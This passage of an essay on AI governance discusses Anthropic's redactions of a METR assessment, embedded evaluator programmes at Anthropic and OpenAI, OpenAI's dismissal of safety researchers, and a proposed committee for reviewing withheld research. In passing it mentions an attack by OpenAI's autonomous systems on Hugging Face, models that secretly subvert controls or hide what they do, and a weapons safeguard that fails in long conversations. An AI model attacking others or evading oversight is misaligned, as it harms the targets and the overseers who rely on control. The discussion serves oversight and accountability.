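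*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) compares the speed-up estimates in the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

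The public sentence was accurate by Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the line was some distance away, when Anthropic thought it might already have crossed that line. Requiring companies to mark their cuts does not help much here, because a mark doesn't show that the missing words expressed a doubt, so someone who had read both versions had to point out the omission.

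The dispute also bears on when Anthropic must bring in reviewers. Compulsory review depends on a similar threshold for automated research, and Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed it. METR, which Anthropic had invited voluntarily, disagreed with how confident Anthropic was on this sort of question.

The second document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

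Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy. If it has found ways to double the speed of AI research, a detailed account of them might help every rival do the same, and the worry behind the assessment is that AI development may become too fast to control. This is a clear example of capability spillover, but as with GPT-4, outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is commercially motivated.

Readers lose more than usual from the redactions because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. When evidence points one way, readers lose little by relying on an expert summary. Here, another economist or machine learning researcher might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it in full.

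The terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which was difficult because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. The table serves a similar purpose to a Vaughn index, but readers cannot use it to challenge the redactions before a judge.

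OpenAI made a different choice about similar material later that month, when Pachocki published the company's measurements of how well its base models predict text. Those figures described results rather than methods, which may be why OpenAI could release them. A company in Anthropic's position could look for a similar measurement that shows the speed of progress without showing how to achieve it.

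### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Until autumn 2026, outside reviewers mostly read what companies had prepared for them. In September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of several AI companies called for slowing frontier development, with "embedded evaluators" as a first step, and promised outsiders access similar to an employee's. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they secretly work against their developers, welcomed the promises but warned that they would achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

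Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team of six from METR, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they received company equipment and workspace. A reviewer who can look around a company may find a problem that never reached a draft, such as the failure of the filters to run on the platforms for Anthropic's contractors.

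Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic says it withholds some facts from the public because they could help malicious people or are commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

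A veto could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusion in its November assessment that was uncomfortable for Anthropic. But a company that can only redact can still make a report much less persuasive by removing most of the important evidence, without changing any of its conclusions. Anthropic could cut only a "narrow" kind of information, but for this subject that included most of what METR had relied on.

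### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

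Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and their unedited reasoning. It may ask for more, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part.

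Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That clause is useful, but most unfavourable findings about an unreleased system are also confidential, so OpenAI could usually request redactions on that ground instead.

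| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed scope over four months | A few models and selected tests over six weeks |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results that are off limits | No veto over reports | Remarks by employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish itself | Anything about models used only internally |
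| Can the assessor disclose the effect of restrictions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limit on internal models could matter a good deal. If Transluce found that a model OpenAI uses for its own research hides what it is doing, it would not be allowed to publish that result. If OpenAI never released the model, the public might never learn of the finding, even though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and Anthropic's risk reports both cover models in internal use. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions that OpenAI's executives have not settled. Outsiders could not ask to read a paper that a company shelved, whereas this committee can read what OpenAI cut, but it is part of the organisation under review.

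Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an employee mentioned to an assessor that the company had abandoned a worrying test. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, and a careful assessor would want confirmation anyway. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then know that there was something to confirm, which they couldn't learn from a Glomar reply.

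The other two arrangements are looser or less developed. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

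He was pleased that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and thought its choices were good, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The Claude model that criticised Anthropic's August redactions had been able to search Slack.

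OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Critics are right that OpenAI fell short of a promise made in September, but the terms are a clear improvement on anything outsiders had at OpenAI a year earlier.

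### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it named the assessors, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

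The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to NPR, Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

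Outsiders cannot settle this because the messages and the investigation are private. Korbak's account is first-hand, but he and OpenAI each have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly right, since a researcher might tell an evaluator something true and important while breaking a rule about how to share it. A company that gives outsiders deep access needs such rules, and without them it would have good reason to give less access.

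Whichever side is right, the episode weakens employees as a check on withholding. An OpenAI researcher who thinks a redaction is unjustified, but is not sure what she may tell an assessor, now has a reason to stay silent. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation to California's Attorney General, but a frank conversation with METR about a paper the company has shelved is not such a report and may not concern a violation.

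The terms of the new programme address the uncertainty by restricting contact. Apollo may talk to employees on a list approved by OpenAI, and can ask to speak to others. If anyone not on the list approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This rule is clear, and employees on the list have less to fear, but an employee who is not on it cannot discuss a complaint about her managers with Apollo in any detail until OpenAI knows she has been in touch. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, but only to recipients the company has chosen, who include a board member when the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the policy, Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop present or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

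### Nobody outside has the list

These outsiders all study particular reports, models or claims. Under the terms they have described, none of them receives a list of the company's unpublished research. A reviewer under section 3.6 might conclude that every redaction in a risk report was justified while a general method for making models safer sat unpublished in another team's files. The random audit that would expose Lab B requires a complete record to sample from, which no outsider has.

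Two proposals would deal with research directly. Wasil and co-authors suggested in 2023 that laboratories use questionnaires and risk review boards before they publish. A questionnaire would reach every paper, including those nobody suspects, and a risk review board could then spend its time on the few whose answers cause concern. Authors who must think about misuse while drafting may also catch a hazard themselves, which would partly answer the flu board's complaint that reviewers see problems too late.

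A board that reviews papers before publication sees only those that someone is trying to publish. It might stop a laboratory from releasing a dangerous method, but it would never see a harmless paper that a manager had told the authors not to submit. To cover such papers, the laboratory would have to require a questionnaire for every finished result and have the board decide whether to withhold it as well as whether to publish it.

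*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, puts the burden there. Besides the committee, with its signed five-part form, public log, review date and appeal, the proposed code has four levels of disclosure, so the committee need not choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

For Lab B's paper on the weapons safeguard that fails in long conversations, the committee would use the first parts of the form to name the likely misusers, people already trying to get such answers, and estimate how much the flaw would help them. It would probably find that withholding the successful prompts removes most of the danger. The laboratory could then publish how often the safeguard fails and under what conditions, and keep the prompts back until it had repaired the safeguard. Without the form, a manager could have called the entire paper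 a security risk.

### Where the procedure might fail

Log entries can themselves reveal sensitive information. If Lab B enters "security, one paper withheld, review in June", attackers learn that one of its safeguards has a flaw and roughly how long they have to find it. An entry for a method withheld because of spillover might be worse, because rivals would learn that a safety team had found something that makes models more powerful, and knowing that an approach works can save a competent team a good deal of searching. Publishing only yearly totals would limit both leaks, provided that someone outside the lab received the full list immediately.

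The workload looks manageable for a large company. Suppose a committee of four spends five hours each on every one of Lab B's 30 restrictions, which takes 600 hours a year. If Lab B lifts no restrictions, by the fifth year the committee also has 120 older ones to review, which adds 480 hours at one hour per member for each. The total is 1,080 hours, a little over half of one employee's working year and a trivial expense for a frontier laboratory. The burden on outsiders is more of a problem, because each outside member would give about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and the people qualified to judge a pathogen result are few and busy. For a small laboratory with ten researchers, the same paperwork might be prohibitive.

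Because of that shortage, the proposal lets a laboratory's own safety team stand in for the outside expert in the relevant field. This is its weakest clause. Without a substitute, a paper could wait months for a qualified virologist. But laboratories will most often need the substitute when a hazard is highly specialised, which is also when the committee's independent reviewer is least able to argue with an insider. She could check that every part of the form was complete, but she couldn't tell whether the estimate of harm was reasonable.

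Safety staff are generally decent judges, and they often want to publish more than their managers do. But their employer pays them, and the signatures that make them accountable also let a manager see who refused to approve a restriction. The clause would do less damage if the log recorded each substitution and if the restriction lapsed after, say, three months unless an outside expert had confirmed it.

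Managers may also be able to get around the committee, because the ladder allows restrictions for commercial confidentiality as well as for hazards. A manager who cannot explain how anyone would misuse a paper might restrict it as a trade secret instead, as Google DeepMind's scientists say their company did with papers that rivals could use. Whether the procedure stops this depends on how hard the committee presses for a reason in commercial cases, where it has no misuse to assess.

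Nobody has tried the procedure. Navaie tested a different part of the code, its scoring rubric, on eight alignment papers and found agreement of 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That suggests people can apply the rubric consistently to finished papers. All eight papers were available to read, so the test could not show how a committee would treat a result that somebody wanted to hide. The proposal includes a four-stage plan for validating the code. It describes laboratories' reluctance to adopt the code first as a coordination problem, because the first adopter would take on burdens and scrutiny that its rivals avoid.

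One company could run a trial without waiting for every laboratory to agree. It could put the results it withheld last year through the form with an outside reviewer who already has access, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. It could publish only the number of restrictions the committee upheld, narrowed or rejected, and the hours the reviews took. The company would learn how often its managers had been too cautious, and outsiders would get the first figure for how much withheld safety research needed to be withheld.
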